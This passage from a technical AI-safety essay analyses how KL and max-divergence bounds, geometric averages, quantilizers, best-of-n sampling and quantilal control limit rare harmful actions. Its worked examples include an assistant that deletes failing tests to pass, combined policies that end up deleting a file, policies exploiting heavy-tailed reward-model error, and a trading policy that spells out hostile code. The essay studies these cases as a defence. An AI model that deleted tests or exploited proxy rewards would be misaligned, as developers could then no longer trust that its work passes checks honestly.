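Each part's KL divergence and max-divergence are both just under 0.7 nats, and their equal mixture is the base policy. But one part gives tabs zero probability and the other gives spaces zero probability, so the geometric average rules out both. Deletion is the only action left, and rescaling raises its probability to 1. For δ = 10⁻⁹, the combined policy's KL divergence from the base is 20.7 nats. Any positive weights in the geometric average give the same result.

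*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this power to exclude an outcome the "veto effect" and presents it as an advantage over mixtures because every member can block outcomes unacceptable to it. This helps if the members veto the harmful action. In this example, they veto each other's preferred harmless actions but not the deletion, which neither was trained to avoid.

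Exact zeros occur in practice. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, suppress a language model's knowledge of recent events to make financial backtests fair. One version of their method compares two small models, one trained on the unwanted text and one on text to keep, and bans the tokens that the first favors most over the second. If two such filters ban different tokens, a geometric average of the filtered models bans both sets.

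The failure also occurs when the probabilities are tiny but not zero. Suppose each part gives its less preferred format a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ instead of 0. Each format's weight in the average is then about 10⁻⁹, the same as deletion's, so the average deletes the file a third of the time. Probabilities this small are easy to reach when the actions are whole responses, because reducing each token's probability by 8% makes a 500-token response about 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely.

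This can also happen without a rare action. In another example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds, and two experts each check a different bed and find nothing. Each expert gives 0.04% to the bed they checked and 49.98% to each of the others. The geometric average gives 94.6% to the bed that neither checked. The KL divergence from a uniform starting point is 0.40 nats for each forecast and 0.85 for the geometric average.

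For forecasts, this concentration is correct because each expert has ruled out a bed. But a policy may avoid an action simply because it prefers another, and the low probability it gives the avoided action is then not evidence in favor of what remains.

### The normalizer bound

The failure leaves a visible trace in the normalizer Z, the total of the weighted products before rescaling. Let g be the geometric average of policies πi with weights wi that sum to one. Dividing g by the base policy and taking logs gives:

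ln [g(a)/π0(a)] = Σi wi ln [πi(a)/π0(a)] + ln(1/Z)

Each log-ratio on the right is at most the max-divergence of that part, D∞(πi ‖ π0). The same limit therefore applies to every action, which gives the bound:

D∞(g ‖ π0) ≤ Σi wi D∞(πi ‖ π0) + ln(1/Z)

The KL divergence is never larger than the max-divergence, so the same bound applies to it. For the two coding assistants, Z is 0.88 and the bound is 1.39 + 0.13 = 1.51 nats. This equals the max-divergence of their geometric average, because both assistants have their largest probability ratio at the same action. For tabs and spaces, Z is δ, and with δ = 10⁻⁹ the bound is 21.4 nats, close to the actual value of 20.7.

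Z shrinks as the parts overlap less. Hamidieh and colleagues note that it is at most 1 and equals 1 only when all the parts are identical.

There is also an exact interpretation. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that every policy P satisfies:

Σi wi KL(P ‖ πi) = KL(P ‖ g) + ln(1/Z)

The weighted average of the parts' log-probabilities is ln g(a) + ln Z. Subtracting this from ln P(a) and averaging over P's actions gives the identity. Its right side is smallest when P = g, which leaves only ln(1/Z). The penalty in the bound is therefore the smallest average KL divergence that any single policy can have from the parts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) credits this characterization of the geometric average to Abbas (2009).

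The identity also matters for developers who never deliberately multiply policies. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* considers training that penalizes the average KL divergence from several reference models. The identity makes this equivalent to penalizing divergence from their geometric average. If the references are the tabs and spaces policies, any policy that ever indents the file has infinite divergence from at least one of them, so its penalty is infinite. The penalty for deleting the file is a finite 20.7 nats, so this training favors deletion.

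When a developer combines models one token at a time, Z for the next token is a sum over the vocabulary, which the developer can easily compute before choosing the token. A combination rule could therefore abstain when Z is too small. For whole responses, the developer usually has to estimate Z. It also shrinks with length, because the Z values of independent decisions multiply. If the coding assistants face ten unrelated tests, their overall Z is 0.88¹⁰, or about 0.28.

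The bound applies only when every part has finite max-divergence. The shifted Gaussians don't, because their probability ratios grow without limit in the direction of the shift. Their geometric average is still safe, for the reason given earlier.

For a full product of two parts, the same steps give a limit equal to the sum of their max-divergences minus ln Z. Z is one plus the covariance of the two probability ratios under the base policy, so it can exceed 1. If the parts tend to favor the same actions, the limit falls slightly below the sum. If they conflict, it rises above the sum, as it does for a geometric average with little overlap.

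### Divergence in the opposite direction

Setting P = π0 in the identity gives a positive result:

KL(π0 ‖ g) = Σi wi KL(π0 ‖ πi) − ln(1/Z)

With the arguments reversed, the divergence averages over the base policy's actions. Since ln(1/Z) is never negative, the reversed divergence of a geometric average can't exceed the average of its parts' reversed divergences. So if KL(π0 ‖ πi) is within some limit for every part, the reversed divergence of their geometric average is within that limit too. For the coding assistants, the reversed divergence is 0.277 nats for each part and 0.149 nats for the geometric average.

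The tabs-and-spaces example doesn't contradict this, because neither part would meet a reversed budget. Part 1 never chooses spaces, which the base policy chooses about half the time, so its reversed divergence is infinite.

By itself, however, a reversed budget gives weak protection against rare disasters. It penalizes a policy for dropping what the base policy does, but not much for adding something new. A policy that causes the one-in-a-million disaster half the time and otherwise follows the base policy has an ordinary KL divergence of 6.2 nats, but a reversed divergence of only 0.69 nats.

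The reversed budget is more useful alongside a max-divergence limit. Because KL(π0 ‖ g) can't be negative, the equation above implies that ln(1/Z) is at most the average of the parts' reversed divergences. So if each part has a max-divergence of at most k and a reversed divergence of at most ρ, the normalizer bound limits the geometric average's max-divergence to k + ρ.

Some policies meet the reversed condition by construction. If a part follows the base policy with probability λ on every action, its reversed divergence is at most ln(1/λ), by the same argument that limits a mixture's saving. In the formatting example, if each part follows the base policy 10% of the time, the geometric average deletes the file with probability only 2.3δ.

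Training can also control this direction. Maximum-likelihood training on samples from the base policy minimizes KL(π0 ‖ π), so a developer can include such samples in a specialist's training data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* also studies a direct penalty on this divergence. It calls this divergence the "forward" KL and the ordinary penalty from the first section the "reverse" KL, as is common.

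The guarantee does not extend to full products. A full product's reversed divergence equals the sum of its parts' reversed divergences plus ln Z, and Z is large when the parts agree. For four Gaussian parts that shift the same coordinate, the sum is 2 nats and ln Z is 6, so the product's reversed divergence is 8 nats, the same as its ordinary divergence.

One practical advantage of the reversed divergence is that a developer can estimate it using only samples from the base policy. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if a policy's rewards average zero under the base policy, the reversed divergence equals the log of the normalizer. An estimate of this log from a finite sample is too low on average, however, so a developer who checks a budget this way should leave a margin.

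### Interpolating toward the base policy

Suppose one of the two policies in a geometric average is the base policy itself. The average then interpolates between a single part π1 and the base policy:

g(a) = π0(a)^(1−w) π1(a)^w / Z

This never increases the KL divergence from π0. The proof uses the identity twice, with π0 and π1 as the two parts. Setting P = π1 shows that ln(1/Z) is at most (1 − w) KL(π1 ‖ π0). Setting P = g shows that ln(1/Z) is at least (1 − w) KL(g ‖ π0). Combining the two inequalities and dividing by 1 − w gives KL(g ‖ π0) ≤ KL(π1 ‖ π0).

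*Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves a more general result. Let f be any score for actions, and let πt be proportional to π0 exp(tf), so that a larger strength t moves the policy further from the base. The rate at which the KL divergence changes is:

d/dt KL(πt ‖ π0) = t Var_πt(f)

A variance is never negative, so the KL divergence never falls as t rises from zero. The max-divergence never falls either, because its rate of change is the largest value of f minus the average of f under πt. Interpolation is the case where f is the log-ratio of π1 and t = w.

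An equally weighted geometric average of n policies is the full product at strength 1/n, so its KL divergence is never larger than the full product's. In the tabs and spaces example, the two divergences are equal because both combinations always delete the file. Adding the base policy to the geometric average doesn't fix this, because it can't restore an action to which one of the averaged policies gives zero probability. Interpolating a quantilizer toward its base policy in this way also leaves it unchanged, because it already keeps the base policy's proportions among the actions it allows.

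Interpolation can tune a trained model without retraining it. Hamidieh and colleagues multiply the log-ratios of their combined policy by an adjustable strength, which for whole responses is equivalent to dividing the KL coefficient β by that strength. With a single part, any strength from 0 to 1 stays within the part's KL budget, but strengths above 1 can exceed it. Because the divergence rises steadily with strength, a simple search can find the strength at which it equals a given budget, similar to the search He and colleagues run at each token.

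In the other version of their method, Merchant and Levy use a related rule that multiplies the large model's token probabilities by the ratio between their two small models' probabilities, raised to an adjustable exponent. Raising the exponent from zero can only move the result further from the large model. But the small models' divergence from each other doesn't give a budget for any exponent, because it is an average over their own text, not the large model's.

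### Bounded log-ratios

A product also has a KL bound if its log-ratios can't vary much. Let f be the sum of the parts' log-ratios for a full product, or their weighted average for a geometric average. Let L be the largest value of f minus its smallest. Then the product's KL divergence from the base policy is at most L²/8.

The proof uses the rate of change above. Raising t from 0 to 1 turns the base policy into the product. A quantity with range L has variance at most L²/4, so the KL divergence rises at a rate of at most tL²/4. Integrating this rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a bound of L²/8. Hamidieh and colleagues obtain the same bound when comparing their product with an ideally trained policy, using Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities.

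The bound is nearly exact for small L but loose for large L. Harrison and Manurangsi (2025), in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*, find the exact worst case while studying differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect an algorithm's output. They compare the output distributions with and without a change to one person's data, under the condition that the log of their ratio stays within a window of width L. The largest possible KL divergence is:

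L/(e^L − 1) + ln[(e^L − 1)/L] − 1

| Range L | L²/8 (nats) | Exact worst case (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 12.5 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 1,250 | 94.4 |

For KL-regularized optima, L is the range of the combined reward divided by β. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and β is 1, each part has a range of at most 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.125 nats. A geometric average of any number of these parts has the same limit, because averaging the rewards can't raise the range above 1. A full product of four parts has a range of up to 4, which raises the limit to 2 nats. This is a 16-fold increase, the same as for four identical Gaussian shifts. The geometric average's divergence may still exceed the actual divergences of its parts, because the bound only guarantees that it stays within their shared limit.

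Pass/fail tests and graded scores have a known range, but a learned reward model's scores may not unless the developer clips them. Merchant and Levy's method could also meet the condition if they clipped the difference between the small models' log-probabilities. With a clipped range of L and an exponent of α, the KL divergence at each token would be at most (αL)²/8.

A known reward range is not enough if β is small. Hamidieh and colleagues trained one specialist to solve math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and set β to 0.01. L is then 100, and even the exact worst case allows 94 nats per answer.

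With a pass/fail reward, the base policy's success rate gives a better upper bound. As β falls toward zero, the optimum approaches the base policy conditioned on success. If the base policy succeeds with probability p, the KL divergence of this limiting policy from the base is ln(1/p), by van Erven and Harremoës' formula for conditional distributions. The optimum's divergence never falls as β decreases, so ln(1/p) is an upper bound for every β. If the base policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, the specialist's divergence on that problem is at most 1.39 nats.

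For a full product of two such specialists, p is the probability that the base policy earns both rewards in the same response. If it earns each reward in a quarter of its responses but both in only one in a million, each specialist is within 1.39 nats of the base policy, while the limit for the product is 13.8 nats.

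## What quantilizers guarantee, and what combination leaves of it

A mixture of policies stays within the KL bound its parts satisfy, but a KL bound is a weak defense against rare disasters. Quantilizers have a stronger guarantee, that their expected cost is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Jessica Taylor proved this in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* adds that quantilizers are the best policies under such a limit. Both results have short proofs.

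### Taylor's guarantee

Let Q be a q-quantilizer for a utility function U. It gives each action above some utility threshold t a probability of π0(a)/q and each action below it a probability of zero. Actions exactly at the threshold get whatever is left. No action therefore has more than 1/q times its base probability. For any cost function c that is never negative, this gives:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a) = E_π0[c] / q

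The designers don't need to know c, only that the base policy's expected cost is tolerable.

The converse also holds. If a policy P meets this bound for every non-negative cost function, then it meets the bound for the function that is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others, which gives P(a) ≤ π0(a)/q. So Taylor's cost bound is equivalent to a max-divergence of at most ln(1/q).

Among all policies that meet the bound, none has higher expected utility than the quantilizer. To prove this, compare Q with any other such policy P:

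Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] [U(a) − t] ≥ 0

Above the threshold, Q has the highest probability allowed, so both brackets are non-negative. Below it, Q is zero and neither bracket is positive. At the threshold, the second bracket is zero. The product of the brackets is therefore never negative, and neither is its sum. Because Q and P each sum to one, t cancels from that sum, which leaves E_Q[U] ≥ E_P[U].

For example, assistant A from the first section never makes an action more than 4 times as likely as the base policy does. A quantilizer with q = ¼ has the same limit. Using A's rewards, it deletes the test 16% of the time, as A does, and patches the function the other 84%. Its expected proxy reward is 2.16, and A's is 1.44. Training A harder, by doubling its rewards, also gives about 2.16 on the original scale, but the resulting policy deletes the test 36% of the time. The quantilizer has a higher KL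 divergence from the base policy than this harder-trained policy does, 1.27 nats compared with 1.03.

The guarantee requires that the proxy reward leave out only harms, or at least that any benefits it leaves out be limited. Carey extends it to an omitted reward that averages at least −k under the base policy and never exceeds c. Then c minus the omitted reward is a non-negative cost, and the quantilizer's true performance falls short of its proxy reward by at most k/q + (1 − q)c/q. With q = 0.1 and k = 1, the shortfall is at most 10 if c is 0 but can reach 55 if c is 5. Without an upper limit on the omitted reward, there is no guarantee, because rare, enormous benefits could offset equally large harms in the base policy's average, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while dropping the benefits.

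Carey approximated quantilizers by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring demonstrations in three simulated tasks. They did better than reinforcement learning in all three, because the reinforcement learners exploited the proxy. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 in the hopping robot task clearly beat plain imitation. In video pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. A network trained on 380 recorded games only approximates the distribution that the theorem covers.

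### Rare events under a KL budget

Suppose an event has probability δ under the base policy and a policy raises it to p. The smallest KL divergence that allows this is:

p ln(p/δ) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − δ)]

A policy achieves this minimum by otherwise keeping the base policy's proportions. The table compares the highest probability possible under a KL budget of 5 nats with the highest possible for a quantilizer with ln(1/q) = 5, which samples from the top 0.67% of actions.

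| Base probability | KL budget of 5 nats | Quantilizer with ln(1/q) = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.27 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.12 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.022 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹⁸ |

If an event has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base policy, the KL budget allows a probability of 27%, while the quantilizer allows about 1.5 in ten million. Making the event rarer under the base policy lowers the KL limit only slowly. For a budget ε and an event with probability δ under the base policy, the probability p under the new policy is at most (ε + ln 2)/ln(1/δ).

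To keep the probability of the one-in-a-billion event below one in a million, a KL budget would have to be about six millionths of a nat, which leaves almost no room for useful training. A max-divergence limit of 6.9 nats also keeps the event below that probability. So a KL bound that survives combination may still protect little. A mixture of policies with 5-nat budgets stays within 5 nats, but it may cause the event more than a quarter of the time.

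### Heavy-tailed reward error

The same weakness affects the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxy rewards that equal true utility plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx). They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy and has a finite mean, some policies earn an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

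The proof constructs such a policy by raising the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, while keeping the relative probabilities on each side of t unchanged. This adds at least about c to the expected reward, while the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) ln(1/F), where F is the base policy's probability of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises.

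Suppose the proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1, so its base mean is 2. Rewards above a million have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in 10,000 increases the mean to about 202, at a KL divergence of only 0.0017 nats. A max-divergence limit of 0.0017 nats would keep the mean below 2.004, because it lets the expected value of any non-negative reward grow by a factor of at most e^0.0017.

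The theorem covers language models, where each token determines the next state and the reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't require the error to be independent of true utility. If true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero also keeps expected utility near the base policy's, so the huge proxy reward is almost all error. The exponential formula for the KL-regularized optimum also fails, because its normalizer is infinite for every β.

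With light tails, the opposite can happen. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, average responses have noisy scores while very good and very bad ones have exact scores. Selecting for extreme scores then favors average responses whose scores were raised by noise, and expected utility returns to its mean under the base policy.

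Quantilizers are also vulnerable to heavy-tailed error. Kwa and colleagues consider conditioning the base policy on a proxy reward above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the proxy's error is independent of utility, has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility, and is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), expected utility falls back to the base policy's as the threshold rises. Lowering q raises the threshold, so it eventually gains no utility over the base policy, while the cost limit keeps rising.

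To see whether this happens with real reward models, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. But their search covered a tiny share of the possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently. A bounded reward rules out the problem, although clipping can create a new one. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits and losses has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both exceed the limit.

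Rare errors can be dangerous even when rewards are bounded. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a base model that seldom produces bad outputs and a judge that mistakenly prefers them. If bad outputs have a base probability of one in a billion and the judge scores them 1 point higher than good ones, the KL-regularized optimum produces them half the time once β falls to 0.048. A developer who checked the judge on samples from the base model would almost certainly miss the error. The paper's bound on the resulting loss depends on the largest ratio of an output's probability under the trained model to its probability under the distribution that supplied the expert-labeled examples. When the base model supplies the examples, the log of that ratio is the max-divergence.

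### Between KL divergence and max-divergence

The main follow-up replaces KL divergence with a Rényi divergence of order α above 1, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that any such budget keeps the expected proxy reward finite if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This includes many heavy tails, but not power laws such as 1/x². The bound doesn't shrink to zero with the budget, so it doesn't show that a tiny budget allows only a tiny change in reward. In their experiments with artificially heavy tails and with adversarial token sequences, higher orders reduced reward inflation compared with KL.

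They also derive the best policy under a Rényi budget that is too small to allow only maximum-reward actions. With a threshold t set by the budget, it is:

π(a) ∝ π0(a) max(R(a) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

As α increases, the exponent approaches zero, and in the limit every action above the threshold gets the same weight, which gives a quantilizer. Intermediate orders protect less than a quantilizer but give a stronger preference among the top actions. For the 1/x² tail, the expected reward stays finite only if the order exceeds 2, whereas a bound on max-divergence requires only that the base mean be finite.

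### Mixtures of quantilizers

Mixing never raises the largest probability ratio, so a mixture of q-quantilizers keeps the 1/q limit. But the mixture is generally no longer optimal, because it reaches that limit only for actions that every quantilizer accepts.

Suppose the base policy generates plans that each have a speed score and an accuracy score, and the developer wants a high total. The two scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. One quantilizer samples from the faster half of the plans, and another samples from the more accurate half.

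| Policy | Largest cost factor | Expected total score |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 1.00 |
| Equal mixture of the two quantilizers | 2 | 1.25 |
| Quantilizer for the total, q = ½ | 2 | 1.33 |
| Full product of the two quantilizers | 4 | 1.50 |
| Quantilizer for the total, q = ¼ | 4 | 1.53 |

The mixture doubles the probability of plans that are both fast and accurate, leaves plans with only one of these qualities at their base probability, and never picks plans with neither. A single quantilizer for the total score achieves a higher expected total under the same limit on expected harm. The full product also scores lower than the best policy under its own limit, because it rejects plans with one excellent score and one just below ½.

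### Products of quantilizers

A quantilizer's probability ratio to the base policy is 1/q on its top set and zero elsewhere, setting aside actions exactly at the threshold. The product of several such ratios is constant on the intersection S of the top sets and zero outside it, so after rescaling, the full product is the base policy restricted to S. Taking the geometric average, which averages the log-ratios, keeps Gaussian policies within their budget but doesn't help quantilizers. It gives the same policy as the full product, because a constant raised to a power is still a constant.

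The product's cost factor is 1/π0(S), and a cost that falls only on S attains it. For two quantilizers that each accept the top 10%, the factor depends entirely on how much their top sets overlap:

| Top sets | Base probability of the intersection | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.1 | 10 |
| Independent | 0.01 | 100 |
| Nearly disjoint | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| Disjoint | 0 | No product exists |

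The factor is 1/q for identical sets and 1/q² for two independent ones, and it grows without bound as the intersection shrinks. If one quantilizer accepts tabs and deletion and the other accepts spaces and deletion, their product always deletes the file, as in the three-action example.

The cost factor can be large even when the quantilizers don't disagree. Suppose ten quantilizers each accept half of the actions by base probability, so each has a cost factor of 2 and a max-divergence of 0.69 nats. If their top sets are independent, the intersection contains one action in 1,024 by base probability, which raises the cost factor to 1,024 and the max-divergence to 6.9 nats. A developer might add ten such filters, each mild by itself, without noticing that together they keep only about 0.1% of actions.

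Very lenient quantilizers are safer to multiply. Each rejects a share 1 − q of the base policy's probability, so k of them together reject at most k(1 − q), however their rankings relate. If that is less than one, the cost factor is at most:

1 / [1 − k(1 − q)]

Ten quantilizers that each reject the worst 5% of the base policy together leave at least half of it, so the factor is at most 2. With only two quantilizers at q = ½, the formula gives no limit.

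A developer can easily estimate the factor by drawing actions from the base policy until one passes every filter, because the average number of draws is exactly 1/π0(S). A product that is slow to sample this way therefore also has a weak guarantee.

### Best-of-n sampling

Sampling exactly from a quantilizer requires the score threshold for the top fraction q, which is hard to compute for whole responses. The usual approximation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. It can return a given response only if that response is among the n samples, which happens with probability at most n times the response's base probability. Its max-divergence from the base model is therefore at most ln n, and its expected cost is at most n times the base model's. These are the same bounds as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

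The proof doesn't depend on how the procedure chooses among the samples. It also works for a random number of samples, with the average number in place of n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, so the limit applies to that method too.

The KL divergence is lower than ln n. Let u be a response's rank by score under the base policy, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use the fact that best-of-n changes the density of rank u from 1 to nu^(n−1). The average of ln u under this density is −1/n, which gives:

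KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound when responses are discrete. If the base model has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without bound as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is rare, since its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a base probability above δ. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a broad family of other divergences.

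Reporting only the KL divergence of best-of-n omits most of its guarantee. With n = 148, the KL divergence is at most 4.0 nats. A general policy within 4.0 nats could cause the one-in-a-billion event 22% of the time, but best-of-148 causes it at most 1.5 times in ten million.

Best-of-n achieves somewhat less utility than a quantilizer at q = 1/n. For large n, it returns a response from outside the top 1/n about 37% of the time. With n = 100, its responses have an average rank of 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the quantilizer.

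Best-of-n can also closely approximate the KL-regularized optimum. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, consider long texts in which each token depends on a limited context and rewards add up along the text. If n grows exponentially with the length, at a rate equal to the KL budget per token, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by the length, goes to zero. The optimum still doesn't get the same protection as best-of-n, because the two policies can differ greatly on rare texts even when the divergence per token is small.

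### Larger n and imperfect rewards

The cost limit grows with n even when the benefit doesn't. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a critical value. Their alternative limits the chi-squared divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, and they prove that its performance doesn't degrade as n grows. The method in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates how heavy the reward's tail is for each prompt and moves between KL and chi-squared regularization accordingly.

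Gui and colleagues show that when true rewards are bounded and the errors are independent of them, more samples keep helping if the errors are Gaussian. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the benefit levels off, and with heavier tails the expected reward eventually returns to the base model's. If errors are largest for poor responses, even Gaussian noise can push best-of-n below random selection. On public sets of responses to real tasks, such failures were rare and all occurred in code generation, but a test with a few hundred samples per prompt can't rule out a failure at larger n.

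Another remedy, which keeps the limit of n, is to choose among the n samples at random, with higher probabilities for higher scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, find that this helps most when the reward model is poor. The gains were modest in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of models that control robots, and no single degree of randomness was best on both of its metrics under every type of scoring error.

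### Products of best-of-n policies

Multiplying best-of-n policies can raise that limit. If two of them use the same ranking, their full product has a density proportional to u^(2n−2), which is best-of-(2n − 1), so the largest ratio rises from n to 2n − 1. If the rankings are independent, the largest ratio is n². The product of two identical quantilizers, by contrast, is the same quantilizer.

Conflicting rankings are much worse. Suppose two best-of-100 policies rank almost all responses in opposite orders, but both rank a one-in-a-billion response first. Each policy alone returns that response with probability at most one in ten million. Their full product returns it almost every time, because every ordinary response is in the lower half of at least one policy's ranking and so has a tiny weight in the product.

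A developer can avoid this by combining the scores instead of the policies, drawing one set of 100 responses and returning the one with the highest total score. The rare response still scores highest, but it has to be among the 100 samples to be returned, so its probability stays below one in ten million. The same limit of 100 applies however many reward models contribute to the total.

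## Bounded policies used repeatedly or on top of one another

Taylor's guarantee covers one decision, but most agents make many. If an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the limit on harm for the whole sequence can be far higher than the limit for any single decision.

### Repeated quantilization

Taylor illustrates this with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base policy picks uniformly, while a quantilizer with q = 12.5% picks uniformly between 0.875 and 1. If the quantilizer plays both games this way, its pairs of numbers are uniform over a square of area 1/64, so every pair in the square is 64 times as likely as under the base policy. If all the harmful pairs lie in that square, the expected cost is 64 times the base policy's.

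The agent could instead quantilize the two games together, ranking pairs of numbers by their total and sampling from the top 12.5%. These pairs add up to at least 1.5 and form a triangle with an area of 1/8, so the expected cost is at most 8 times the base policy's.

| Method | Largest cost factor | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 1.000 |
| Each game separately, q = 35.4% | 8 | 1.646 |
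| Both games together, q = 12.5% | 8 | 1.667 |
| Each game separately, q = 12.5% | 64 | 1.875 |
| Both games together, q = 1.6% | 64 | 1.882 |

Separate quantilizers for two games can match the joint quantilizer's limit with little loss of utility if each uses the square root of q, but the loss is large for many games. To keep the factor at 8 over 100 games, each separate quantilizer could reject only the worst 2% of numbers, which would add about 1 point to the base policy's expected total of 50. Quantilizing all 100 games together would add about 4.8 points, but the agent would have to rank complete plans for the 100 games.

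When an agent uses any policy for n independent decisions, the probability ratios multiply, so the max-divergence of the sequence is n times that of one decision. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is also n times as large. The bound lets expected cost rise by a factor of up to the exponential of the max-divergence, which grows exponentially with n. For ten uses of a 12.5% quantilizer, that factor is 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

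For example, assistant A deletes a failing test 16% of the time, compared with 4% for the base policy. If it faces ten unrelated failing tests, it is about a million times as likely as the base policy to delete all ten. The probability is still about one in 91 million, so the increase matters only if deleting all ten would be far worse than deleting a few.

### Costs that add up

Taylor points out that the original factor of 1/q returns if the total cost is a sum of separate costs, one for each decision. The expected cost of each decision is at most 1/q times the base policy's, and expectations add:

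E_Q[c1(a1) + … + cn(an)] ≤ (1/q) E_π0[c1(a1) + … + cn(an)]

In the coding example, assistant A deletes 1.6 of the ten tests on average and the base policy deletes 0.4. The ratio is 4, the same as it would be for one test or a thousand.

Assuming that costs are additive can be dangerous. Taylor imagines a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base policy that does each half the time. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. A million bits could be enough to encode a hostile AI. A policy that spelled out this code would make each trade only twice as likely as the base policy does, so anyone who assumed additive costs would conclude that it was at most twice as harmful. But the base policy would produce that file with probability 2^(−1,000,000).

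Each trade is ordinary, and all the harm comes from the pattern. Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade separately would not produce the harmful code. A ranking of trades by profit, for example, is unrelated to the file. The example shows only that limiting each decision doesn't rule out such a policy. A less exotic case would be a coding assistant that builds a security hole from many small edits, each of which a competent programmer might make.

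Taylor asks whether some intermediate assumption could make separate quantilization safe without ignoring patterns altogether. One candidate is that the cost is a sum of terms that each depend on at most m decisions. By the same argument, quantilizing separately makes any combination of m choices at most 1/q^m times as likely, so the expected cost rises by at most this factor, however many decisions there are. If harms arise only from pairs of decisions, a 12.5% quantilizer raises the expected cost at most 64-fold, whether it plays two games or a thousand. In the trading example, m is a million, so the bound on the increase is a factor of 1/q^1,000,000.

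### Quantilal control

Even when costs add across decisions, the per-decision bounds can multiply if earlier decisions determine which states the agent reaches later. Suppose ten doors in a row lead to a vault, and at each door the base policy goes on or turns back with equal probability, so it reaches the vault one time in 1,024. A quantilizer with q = ½ that prefers to go on always reaches it. If the vault is the only costly state, the quantilizer's expected cost is 1,024 times the base policy's, although it never makes an action more than twice as likely as the base policy does.

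Quantilal control, which the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed, avoids this problem by limiting how often the agent visits each state. It applies to finite Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Later visits count for less, according to a discount factor λ between 0 and 1:

Zπ(s) = (1 − λ) Σt λ^t Pr(s_t = s under π)

These discounted visit frequencies add up to one. The designers know the reward R(s) for each state, but not the penalty P(s), which is never negative. They assume only that the base policy's expected discounted penalty is at most η. The quantilal policy maximizes expected reward minus expected penalty for the worst such penalty, which Kosoy proves is the same as maximizing:

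Σs Zπ(s) R(s) − η maxs [Zπ(s) / Zπ0(s)]

The proof resembles Taylor's but uses visits instead of action probabilities. The policy's expected penalty is Σs Zπ(s) P(s). The policy visits each state at most as often as the base policy does times the largest ratio, so its expected penalty is at most η times that ratio. The expected penalty reaches this bound when the penalty falls entirely on the state with the largest ratio. In the vault example, an agent with a maximum ratio of 2 can reach the vault at most one time in 512.

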